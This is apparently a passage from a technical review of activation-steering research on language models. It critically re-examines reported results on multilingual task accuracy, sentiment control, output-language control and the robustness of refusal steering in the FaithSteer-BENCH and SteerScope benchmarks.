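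On school maths problems in 12 languages, steering raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.0 to 65.9 per cent. Examples in the target language gave 68.2 per cent, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap. Over three runs with different examples and different data for the vectors, the mean gain was 5.29 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.04 to 7.77; standard deviation between languages 1.62). Average gains ranged from 2 points in Japanese to 8 in Catalan. The gains were just under 3 points on two other tasks, and between 0.7 and 2.9 points in two Qwen models.

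### Whether the right language matters

Adding any vector might change a model's accuracy, especially after a search over 96 settings. Kirtane and Huang therefore replaced each language's vector with a random one, or with the most or least similar vector from another language. They rescaled every substitute to the original vector's length and repeated the search.

| Vector added | Mean accuracy on maths | Gain |
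|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01% | – |
| Own language | 65.87% | 4.86 |
| Nearest language | 63.59% | 2.58 |
| Random direction | 62.43% | 1.42 |
| Farthest language | 62.10% | 1.09 |

Scores with the random and farthest-language vectors differ by 0.33 points, or about three of the 1,008 test questions, so a vector for a very different language is no more useful than a random one. All the language vectors point away from English. If moving away from English were enough to help, the farthest language's vector should have beaten the random one. The random vector's gain also suggests that up to 1.4 of the 4.9 points are unrelated to language.

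On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the language direction seems to matter much less. Random vectors produced 2.0 points of the 2.9-point gain in Llama, and 0.5 of the 0.7-point gain in the smaller Qwen model.

The advantage of the nearest language is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Catalan's vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64 to 71 per cent, close to the 74 per cent reached with Galician's own vector, but Galician's vector did not change accuracy in Catalan. Each language had 84 test questions, so a single question changes accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The farthest language was Chinese or Bengali in 10 of the 12 cases, so the average for the farthest language depends heavily on those two vectors.

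### One setting for every language

Much of the benefit depends on tuning the settings for each language. When Kirtane and Huang used the same layer, strength and position for all languages, the gain on maths fell from 4.9 to 2.0 points, and the gains on the other two tasks fell from 2.9 to 1.5 and from 2.8 to 1.6. Swahili kept its whole gain on maths, but steering lowered accuracy in Spanish from 77 to 70 per cent. Each language still had its own vector, so these losses come only from sharing the settings.

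The source of the vector matters too. Vectors from ordinary translated sentences raised accuracy on maths by 1 point but lowered it by 2.5 points on the sentence task. In Qwen2.5-7B, Kirtane and Huang moved vectors between their three tasks in all six directions, and only one transfer beat the unsteered baseline by more than a point. They conclude that the effects generalise across most tasks, which seems to overstate this result. The number of examples in the extraction texts mattered little. In Llama, vectors from single question-answer pairs gave 65.7 per cent accuracy on maths, against 65.9 for vectors from groups of six. The steered prompts always contained six examples, so the experiment did not test how the benefit changes with their number.

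Having the model translate the examples into the target language worked about as well as steering, at 66.1 per cent. Kirtane and Huang consider it a disadvantage that the model must generate extra text for every question. But their English examples don't change between questions, so a developer could translate them once and reuse the translations.

### Moving prompts towards English

Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, also try to improve weak performance, but they steer in the opposite direction. They move the activations of a non-English prompt towards those of its English translation, on the theory that models handle many tasks best in English.

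One version trains a vector v to minimise the average squared distance between h(prompt) + v and h(English translation). The exact solution is the mean difference between the two activations, so a fully trained vector should be close to an ordinary difference in means. The other version trains the vector to make English responses more likely and target-language responses less likely, and did better in most tests. On maths problems in ten languages, it raised the accuracy of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, from 32.6 to 38.6 per cent, while translating the questions with Google Translate gave 37.6 per cent. In Llama 2 7B, steering raised accuracy from 19.6 to 22.9 per cent, while translation gave 25.0 per cent.

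Mahmoud and colleagues then applied one language's vector to another and found that transfer was better between languages with similar representations. This agrees with the averages of Kirtane and Huang, although the vectors point in opposite directions. However, Mahmoud and colleagues tested only six transfers, including Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, and chose the pairs for their similarity, so the selection includes few distant languages. They also did not compare against a random vector, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on language.

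These vectors also do harm when the prompt is already in English. Llama 2's accuracy on English maths problems fell from 32.0 per cent to between 24.8 and 31.6, depending on the vector. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the harm grows with a language's distance from English, but their figures for Llama 2 fit this poorly, since the Bengali vector lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and the French one by 5.6. Either way, a developer would need to detect the language of each prompt before deciding whether to steer.

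### Keeping a sentiment across languages

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim as the refusal experiments, but for positive or negative tone. They build each vector from words that people have rated from unpleasant to pleasant, subtracting the mean activation of the most unpleasant words from that of the most pleasant ones. One version uses only English words, and the other pools words from all 11 languages in the test. They add only the parts of the vector that helped a classifier tell the two groups of words apart, because adding all of it often produced gibberish.

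Three small models continued 1,000 neutral openings per language, such as "He turned on the computer", with steering towards both positive and negative sentiment. A continuation counts as a success only if it has the intended sentiment and is in the language of the prompt. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the English-only vector first and the multilingual one second.

| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
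|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 / 94.3 | 44.5 / 45.1 | 66.4 / 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 / 90.5 | 45.4 / 46.1 | 53.8 / 53.4 |
| Chinese | 86.8 / 86.2 | 53.4 / 48.0 | 34.3 / 33.1 |
| Japanese | 80.2 / 76.8 | 23.9 / 23.5 | 20.8 / 18.9 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 / 82.0 | 42.9 / 46.8 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Icelandic | 62.3 / 66.8 | 12.1 / 10.9 | 20.0 / 23.1 |
| Estonian | 78.0 / 77.8 | 19.2 / 23.5 | 22.1 / 25.4 |
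| Basque | 54.7 / 60.7 | 9.2 / 12.2 | 19.6 / 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 / 58.9 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 / 37.9 | 10.2 / 9.8 | 4.7 / 4.2 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 / 27.2 | 4.7 / 5.7 | 7.5 / 5.9 |

The choice of word list matters far less than the model and the language. The multilingual vector was better on average by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the four languages from Indonesian to Basque. In the three languages with the fewest resources, its advantage was statistically significant only in Gemma. Laurent and colleagues present it as the better choice for mid- and low-resource languages, which is fair for mid-resource languages but doubtful for low-resource ones.

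The success rates are low partly because some of the texts are in the wrong language. With the English vector, Gemma produced the intended sentiment in 57 per cent of the Sundanese cases, but only half of the texts were in Sundanese. Laurent and colleagues show that the unsteered continuations are mostly neutral, but they don't report how many are in Sundanese, so it is unclear how much of the drift into other languages comes from steering and how much from the model's ordinary weakness in Sundanese.

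Strong steering often made the text incoherent, especially when the English vector was used on other languages. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to vector length. The English vector is longer than the multilingual one, and vectors built from Javanese words are much shorter than either, so steering that suits English may be too strong for Javanese. They tested part of this explanation in Gemma on Hausa by shrinking the English vector to the length of the multilingual one and applying it at the same strength. The success rate rose from 54.6 to 56.1 per cent, still below the multilingual vector's 58.9. The remaining difference was statistically significant for sentiment alone but not for the success rate, so it's unclear how much the multilingual vector's direction itself adds.

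Errors in the automatic judge are also large compared with many of these differences. Its labels were right for 97 per cent of the English texts that a person checked and 78 per cent of the Javanese ones. The non-English word lists are machine translations that keep the English ratings, so the multilingual vector still reflects English ideas of what is pleasant.

### Choosing the output language

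Some experiments deliberately change the language a model answers in, a change that would spoil a sentiment experiment in Sundanese. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of making a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions, each in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model receives all 2,240 versions of the questions.

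A language classifier measures F, the share of answers in the target language. Another language model rates how relevant and coherent each answer is, whatever its language, and the average rating gives R, also between 0 and 1. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2FR / (F + R)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. For example, when the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to respond in English, only 3.7 per cent of the answers were in English, although their relevance was 92.6 per cent. The ordinary average of the two is 48, but the harmonic mean is 7.1. One question in 32 was already in English, so the model almost always answered in the language of the question despite the instruction.

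The steering vector is the mean activation in the target language minus the mean activation in the question's language, calculated from ten million tokens per language. The table compares it with a short instruction in English, such as "Respond in German".

| Target language | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, steering | Aya Expanse 8B, instruction | Aya Expanse 8B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
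| English | 7.1 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| German | 70.6 | 95.4 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 | 53.9 | 30.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 | 82.5 | 44.4 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| Average of all 32 | 67.7 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 83.1 |

Writing the instruction in the target language gave similar averages, 67.3 in Llama and 88.9 in Aya. On average, steering therefore scores higher than prompting in Llama but lower in Aya, a model built for multilingual use. Even in Llama, the English instruction scored higher than steering in six languages, including Swahili, Georgian and Maltese, where help with the output language may be most useful. The comparison also favours steering, because Gurgurov and colleagues searched for the best steering layer and strength but used a fixed short instruction for each kind of prompt. A clearer instruction might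 have prevented Llama's failure with English.

### Which layer to steer

The best steering strength in Llama depended on the layer. A strength of 1 was enough in early layers, where a strength of 5 badly damaged the text, but 5 worked best around layer 20. Someone who moves a vector to another layer therefore can't assume the same strength will work.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers a way to choose the layer before any steering. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that convert an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each non-zero number stands for something recognisable, such as text in French. Most available autoencoders were trained mainly on English text, which may be one reason steering through an autoencoder scored only 42.3 in the tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, half the score of direct steering.

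The experiments compare autoencoders trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages with autoencoders trained on the same amount of English. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries. In Llama 3.1 8B, translations and summaries improved less, and control of the output language was about the same.

The rule for choosing a layer uses the correlations between the vectors of all the languages. Let f be the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of its eigenvalues, which is the share of the variation that lies along a single axis. It would be 1 if all the vectors lay along one line, and about 0.05 if 21 vectors were uncorrelated. The rule treats f as a measure of what the languages share and 1 − f as a measure of how distinct they are, and selects layers where f is close to one half. The reasoning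 is that steering needs distinct languages to reach the right target and shared structure to keep the text fluent.

The rule picks a region around layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. These layers gave the best overall balance of language control and text quality when the prompt was in one language and the desired output in another. The rule predicted this without using any steering results, though for only two models. Gurgurov and colleagues found a different best layer, layer 20, in the chat version of the same Llama model, but they steered the activations directly and used different tasks.

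The best layer for steering also changed when the prompt was already in the desired output language. In Llama, the benefit then kept growing towards the last layers, while in Gemma earlier layers worked better. Tuning the layer on such prompts may therefore lead to a choice that works poorly when the prompt and output languages differ.

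## A stress test at one fixed steering strength

Many of the better results with new languages depend on retuning the steering strength for each one. When Kirtane and Huang used the same settings for every language, they lost more than half of their gain on maths. Ding and colleagues rule out retuning in their March 2026 benchmark, FaithSteer-BENCH. They choose a layer and strength for each model and method on ordinary English questions, and keep both when they change the prompts or the data used to extract the vector. They test prompts translated into Chinese and vectors extracted from few samples on the same models and questions, so the two can be compared directly.

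### Methods, questions and settings

Ding and colleagues compare four ways of computing a vector from contrast pairs. Two are CAA and ITI, which appeared earlier. The other two use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. One applies PCA to the differences between paired activations, and the other, called TopPC, applies it to the activations themselves.

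Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare the same four methods and explain why PCA can miss the behaviour. If the two activations in every pair differ by the same vector, the average difference recovers that vector, but PCA has no direction to find because the differences don't vary. Ding and colleagues found that both PCA methods made Llama 2 7B Chat less likely to refuse on refusal questions than it was without steering. They report the translation test only for CAA and ITI.

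The questions cover eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and acceptance of correction. Each question has two possible answers. The refusal questions come from Panickssery and colleagues. One is about how to plagiarise an essay without being caught, and the possible answers are a tip and a refusal.

The main score is the average probability of the target answer, or APC:

APC = (1/N) × Σ [ probability of the target answer to question i ]

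If the target answers to three questions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, APC is their mean, 0.6. Accuracy is two out of three, because it counts only whether the target answer is the more likely one. If steering raised the last probability to 0.45, APC would rise to 0.65 and accuracy would stay the same.

For CAA, Ding and colleagues tried strengths from −2 to 2 and chose 1 for all four models in the main comparison. For the other methods, they tried strengths up to 24 and chose 20, except in Gemma 7B, where they chose 2. The methods produce vectors of different lengths, so a strength of 20 with one method does not necessarily steer a model more strongly than a strength of 1 with another.

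### Three gates

A method has to pass three tests, which Ding and colleagues call gates.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | APC of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy at least 0.05 above it; variance of at most 0.020 |
| Other abilities | Average accuracy on four unrelated tests falls by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | APC in the worst stress test is at least 80 per cent of APC on the ordinary prompts |

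The variance is meant to show whether steering affects all questions similarly, but Ding and colleagues define it in two ways. One uses the change in each question's probability. The other uses whether each answer is correct, which would keep the variance above 0.020 unless the model got nearly all the questions right or nearly all wrong. The published values fit the first definition.

Ding and colleagues run six stress tests. In one they build the vector from fewer pairs, and in another they translate the questions into Chinese. In the other four, they give the model a role, impose a rule such as always siding with humans, relabel the options from A and B to 1 and 2, or put the question into a text encoding that hides its ordinary wording.

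Only refusal has results for all six stress tests, and only for CAA and ITI. None of the eight combinations of model and method passed the control gate. In Gemma 7B, steering raised APC by 0.16 with CAA and 0.22 with ITI, but the final scores of 0.58 and 0.64 were too low. Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 0.65 to 0.77 with either method, but this gain was too small. In all four models, CAA passed the gate for other abilities and ITI failed it, with losses of 5 to 11 percentage points. Only Gemma 7B with CAA passed the robustness gate.

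### Fewer contrast pairs

Ding and colleagues' "few-shot prompt minimality" stress test examines steering vectors extracted from few samples. They build the vector from 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the contrast pairs, average the results over three random draws, and do not change the test questions, layer or strength. The results therefore give no evidence about how in-context examples affect steering.

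The detailed results cover 10 per cent of the pairs. If Ding and colleagues started from the full sets of Panickssery and colleagues, that is about 41 of 408 pairs for refusal and 100 of 1,000 for hallucination.

They measure robustness by raw retention, the steered score under stress divided by the steered score on the original prompts:

raw retention = APC under stress / APC on the original prompts

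The table gives APC and raw retention for refusal.

| Model and method | Unsteered, English | Steered, English | Steered, 10% of pairs | Steered, Chinese | Retention, 10% of pairs | Retention, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.039 | 0.935 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.987 | 0.893 |
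| Llama 2 13B Chat, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.040 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.000 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.983 | 1.034 |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.016 | 0.938 |

Using a tenth of the pairs made almost no difference, with raw retention between 0.983 and 1.040. The test questions are the same, so the unsteered score is too, and subtracting it gives a stricter check. By that measure, the vectors built from fewer pairs produced between 88 and 138 per cent of the gain from the full set. The range is wide mainly because the gains are small. In Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, the 88 per cent is a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.08.

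Braun measured how quickly CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat converge as pairs are added. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. The similarity rose faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. If the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, a behaviour with a similarity of 0.9 at 100 pairs would have a similarity of roughly 0.8 at 41.

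This loss of precision need not weaken steering. The mean of a random subset of pairs equals, in expectation, the mean of all the pairs, so a CAA vector from 41 pairs pushes about as far in the original direction as the full vector does, unless it is rescaled. The sampling error adds movement in other directions. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, this sideways movement is three quarters as large as the push in the original direction, and the vector is 25 per cent longer than the full one.

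The extra length might matter at a fixed strength. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vegan-persona vectors built from few pairs worked best at lower strengths than those built from many, so a strength tuned with all the pairs could be too high for a vector built from a few. Ding and colleagues saw no sign of this in refusal, but their test might not detect it. They checked other abilities only with vectors built from all the pairs, and Hao and colleagues found that those abilities suffered when they used very few.

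### What raw retention hides in Chinese

Translation lowered the scores more than a smaller sample did. Raw retention in Chinese ranged from 0.848 to 1.034, so every combination cleared the 0.80 threshold. But raw retention includes whatever the model would have scored without steering. Write b for the unsteered score and g for the gain from steering. If the vector had no effect at all in Chinese, and the unsteered score were the same as in English, raw retention would be

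b / (b + g)

This ratio is at least 0.80 whenever the gain is no more than a quarter of the unsteered score. For Llama 2 7B Chat it would be 0.65/0.77, or 0.84. On this assumption, a vector with no effect in Chinese would pass in six of the eight combinations and fail only in Gemma 7B, where the unsteered score is low and the gain is large. The measure therefore favours methods that barely steer, because losing a small gain lowers the ratio only slightly.

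Qwen2.5 7B with CAA shows how misleading this can be. Its APC fell from 0.66 in English to 0.56 in Chinese, below the 0.62 it scored in English without steering, yet its raw retention of 0.848 still passes. Accuracy fell much further, from 0.82 to 0.58, and the same ratio for accuracy would be 0.71, which fails.

We can't tell how much of such a fall comes from steering, because Ding and colleagues give no unsteered scores in Chinese. In Llama 2 7B Chat with CAA, APC fell from 0.77 to 0.72. The share of the gain that survived depends entirely on the missing number:

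| Assumed unsteered score in Chinese | Gain in Chinese | Share of the English gain kept | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 100% | 0.935 |
| 0.65 (same as in English) | 0.07 | 58% | 0.935 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 17% | 0.935 |

If the unsteered score is the same in both languages, more than 40 per cent of the gain is lost. CAA would then have no effect in Chinese on Llama 2 13B Chat, whose steered Chinese score equals its unsteered English score. Steering Qwen in Chinese would do harm, and only Gemma would keep most of its gain with both methods. The missing unsteered Chinese scores might change these results considerably, since the same model can refuse more or less often in Chinese than in English. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using gain retention, which compares improvements over the unsteered model in each language.

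The same gap affects some of the other tests. Giving Llama 2 13B Chat a role raised its steered APC from 0.75 to 0.86, a raw retention of 1.147. The role might have strengthened the vector's effect or made the model more likely to refuse whether or not it was steered.

### Why the robustness gate fails

Seven of the eight combinations failed the robustness gate, and in all seven the worst result came from the encoded questions. Neither Chinese nor the smaller samples explain these failures. Without the encoded questions, only Llama 2 7B Chat with ITI would have failed, because the imposed rule lowered its raw retention to 0.766.

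On the encoded questions, APC was between 0.46 and 0.51 for every model and method. Random guessing between two options gives 0.50, so the models probably couldn't read the questions, and a steering vector couldn't be expected to fix that. Unsteered scores on these questions would show whether the models could read them, but Ding and colleagues don't report those scores.

The single pass also looks doubtful. Gemma 7B with CAA scored 0.48 on the encoded questions, no better than guessing. It passed because it scored only 0.58 on the ordinary questions, which made the ratio 0.828. Llama 2 7B Chat scored slightly higher on the encoded questions, at 0.51, but failed because it scored 0.77 on the ordinary ones. A steered model that scores below 0.625 on the ordinary questions can pass this gate by guessing on the encoded ones. Ding and colleagues present the Gemma result as their one comparatively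 robust case, but their figures don't support that description.

### The size of the test and a repeated set of figures

Ding and colleagues don't state how many questions they used for each behaviour, but they appear to have used 50 for seven of the eight, because the accuracies for those seven on ordinary prompts are all multiples of 0.02. Panickssery and colleagues tested each behaviour on 50 questions, which supports this inference. The accuracies for the eighth behaviour, survival instinct, fit 43 questions.

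With 50 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by 2 percentage points and can change APC by up to 0.02. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual error bars, which assume a large sample, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Intervals calculated without that assumption are still wide. Llama 2 7B Chat with CAA chose the refusal on 39 of the 50 ordinary questions (78 per cent), with a 95 per cent interval from about 65 to 87 per cent. The unsteered accuracy of 66 per cent is just inside that interval.

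Comparing the same questions before and after a change would be more precise, but Ding and colleagues don't publish that comparison. Small differences, such as those between full and reduced sets of pairs, could come from one or two questions. The drop in Qwen's accuracy in Chinese is harder to attribute to chance, since it amounts to 12 fewer correct answers out of 50.

The hallucination results for Llama 2 7B Chat have a more serious problem. On ordinary prompts, all 15 published figures (accuracy, APC and variance for the unsteered model and all four methods) are identical to those for acceptance of correction. A coincidence is very unlikely, so one set was probably copied over the other by mistake. The shared unsteered APC is 0.59, while Panickssery and colleagues report 0.64 for acceptance of correction and 0.81 for hallucination in the same model. This suggests that the hallucination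 figures are wrong.

One of the most striking results of the few-sample test depends on those figures. PCA appears to give an accuracy of 0.28 on hallucination with all the pairs, and 0.73 with a tenth of them. Taken at face value, these figures mean that discarding 90 per cent of the data turned a harmful vector into a useful one. If the 0.28 belongs to the other behaviour, the comparison is invalid. Even if the figures are correct, a large jump could have a trivial cause. PCA finds a line but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive, so vectors from different samples can point in opposite directions unless the experimenter fixes the sign.

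The apparent fall in CAA's APC on the same questions, from 0.78 to 0.69, is just as uncertain. So are the falls that Ding and colleagues report for this model and behaviour in the other stress tests. The hallucination figures for the other three models don't have this problem. In those models, CAA and ITI with a tenth of the pairs stayed within 0.01 of their full-data APC, except for ITI in Gemma, which rose from 0.75 to 0.80.

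### A consistent push without control

Ding and colleagues also measured how steering changes activations later in the model. For each question, they subtracted the activation without steering from the activation with it. They then calculated the average length of this change and the consistency of its direction, which is the average cosine similarity between each question's change and the mean change. The consistency is 1 if steering moves every activation in the same direction.

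They report these measurements under stress for two cases, both with encoded refusal questions.

| Case | Questions | Length of the change | Consistency of direction | APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, ITI | Ordinary | 54.7 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, ITI | Encoded | 62.4 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | Ordinary | 16.9 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | Encoded | 30.8 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

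In both cases, the change became longer and more consistent while APC fell to about the level of guessing. A steering vector can therefore keep pushing the activations in a steady direction without controlling the answer. The change may be consistent because the model can't decode the encoded questions and may represent them similarly. The questions also share a fixed instruction, so the later layers may respond to the push in nearly the same way for all of them.

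Ding and colleagues treat Llama as a failure despite its consistent direction, and Gemma as a success that the consistent direction helps to explain. But the measurements moved the same way in both cases, as did APC. The gate separates the two cases only because Gemma started from a lower score.

The paper also calls the length of the change "alignment" and sometimes describes it as a measure of whether the change follows the steering vector, but the formula measures only size. This affects the paper's explanation of why ITI damaged other abilities in Llama 2 7B Chat and CAA did not. The explanation is based on the overlap between each steering vector and the directions that matter for the unrelated tests, but the overlaps are almost equal, at 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for CAA. The change caused by ITI was about 64 times as long as the change caused by CAA, which seems a much more likely cause.

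Ding and colleagues didn't take any of these measurements on the Chinese questions, so their results can't show whether the lower scores there come from a lower starting score or from a vector that no longer points in the right direction.

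## A benchmark of steering methods in five languages

SteerScope, an October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares 23 methods on the chat versions of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model. Yang and colleagues built all of them from English text, chose one strength for each adjustable method, and used that strength for open-ended requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They also measured the unsteered model in every language they tested, whereas Ding and colleagues give no unsteered scores in Chinese.

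Steering here is meant to bring a given concept into the answer. The 500 concepts are descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of English answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one expresses the concept. The language test uses 50 concepts with 20 requests each, and the requests are the same in all five languages. The translations come from *PLUG* (2023), which hired professional translators who were native speakers. The refusal experiments, by contrast, relied mostly on machine translation.

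### The overall score and gain retention

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the request (R) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often. An answer that expresses the concept weakly but is fully relevant and fluent has ratings of 1, 2 and 2 and scores 1.5. If its fluency falls to 1, the score falls to 1.2.

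However, the overall score can miss damage caused by steering. An answer without the concept scores 0 however good it is otherwise, and most unsteered answers presumably lack the concept. If steering turns such an answer into gibberish without adding the concept, the score stays at 0. The separate ratings therefore matter as much as the overall score.

Gain retention compares the improvement over the unsteered model in the new languages with the improvement in English:

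gain retention = average overall gain in the four other languages / overall gain in English

In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a difference-in-means vector raises the overall score by 0.219 in English and by 0.101 in the other languages, so it keeps 46 per cent of its English gain. A vector that has no effect outside English has a gain retention of zero, though its raw retention could still be high. Yang and colleagues report gain retention only when the English gain is at least 0.1, because a smaller denominator would make the ratio unstable.

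### Results in the smaller model

Thirteen methods cleared that threshold in Gemma 2 2B. One prompting method uses an instruction that a language model wrote for each concept, and a simpler one uses a fixed sentence with the concept filled in. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) retrains the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small addition to them. SSV, ReFT-r1 and RePS each train a steering vector, and LoReFT trains a slightly more flexible change to the activations at several layers. HyperSteer and FLAS use a separate network to compute the steering from a description of the concept. The two PSR methods adjust the steering at each token, A-PSR at every layer and S-PSR at only one.

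The table lists the English figure first, then the average for the other four languages. A loss is the drop in rating relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Simple prompting | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.98 |
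| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.82 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| SFT | 1.17 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.68 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.66 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.57 |
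| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 0.57 |
| SSV | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 |

Difference in means and FLAS have almost the same retention but fail in different ways. Difference in means keeps its concept gain, at 0.314 in English and 0.309 in the other languages, but its loss of relevance grows from 0.265 to 0.606 and its loss of fluency from 0.260 to 0.578. The vector apparently still points towards the concept, but steering with it harms the output more. This fits the earlier conjecture that the margin for error is smaller in languages other than English. Weaker steering might have given a better balance between concept gain and these losses, but Yang and colleagues tried only one strength outside English.

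FLAS's concept gain falls from 1.061 to 0.465. Its loss of relevance shrinks slightly, perhaps because an answer without the concept can stay closer to the question. Like FLAS, HyperSteer and A-PSR calculate their push from the current activation and learned to do so on English text, but they keep their concept gains, so this can't fully explain the drop in FLAS.

The first pattern is more common. Steering harms relevance more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods and harms fluency more for 9, although one difference in each group is negligible. HyperSteer, RePS, SSV and ReFT-r1 keep nearly their full concept gain while their side effects grow. An experimenter who checked only whether the concept appeared would conclude that these methods work about as well in the other languages as in English.

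### Results in the larger model

Most methods that passed the threshold in both models kept more of their gain in Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the overall gains for ten of the fifteen methods that passed it in that model.

| Method | Gain in English | Gain in other languages | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| A-PSR | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
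| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| S-PSR | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Difference in means | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Simple prompting | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HyperSteer | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

Someone choosing a steering method needs to know both the size of its effect and its retention, the share of that effect that remains in the other languages. The linear probe, which steers along a direction taken from a trained classifier, has the highest retention but one of the smallest effects. Difference in means keeps 88 per cent of its gain and FLAS only 70 per cent, but FLAS still has twice the effect of difference in means in the other languages.

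High retention also doesn't rule out larger side effects. With difference in means, the loss of relevance rises from 0.379 in English to 0.666 outside it, but the concept gain also rises, from 0.457 to 0.536, which offsets much of that loss in the overall score. Steering reduces relevance more outside English for 14 of the 15 methods, and fluency for 10. FLAS does much better than in the smaller model, keeping most of its concept gain outside English (1.011, against 1.150 in English).

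The larger model may be better at the other languages. Before chat training, Gemma 2 9B scored 57.3 on a multilingual set of school maths problems and the 2B model scored 18.7, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). But Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20 for every method that steers a single layer. That layer is about 77 per cent of the way through the smaller model and 48 per cent of the way through the larger one, so the depth of the steering could also explain the difference.

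### How many training examples each method needs

SteerScope also tests few-sample extraction, in English only. Yang and colleagues retrained the methods on 6, 12, 36 or 72 of the 144 answers for each concept and kept the strength chosen with the full set. They divided each overall gain by the gain with all 144 answers. In the larger model, HyperSteer and difference in means kept a relatively large part of their effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

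HyperSteer's result is less surprising than it looks, because its network had already been trained before it was given these examples. It then learned from all the concepts together, so it had more examples in total than the few for each concept.

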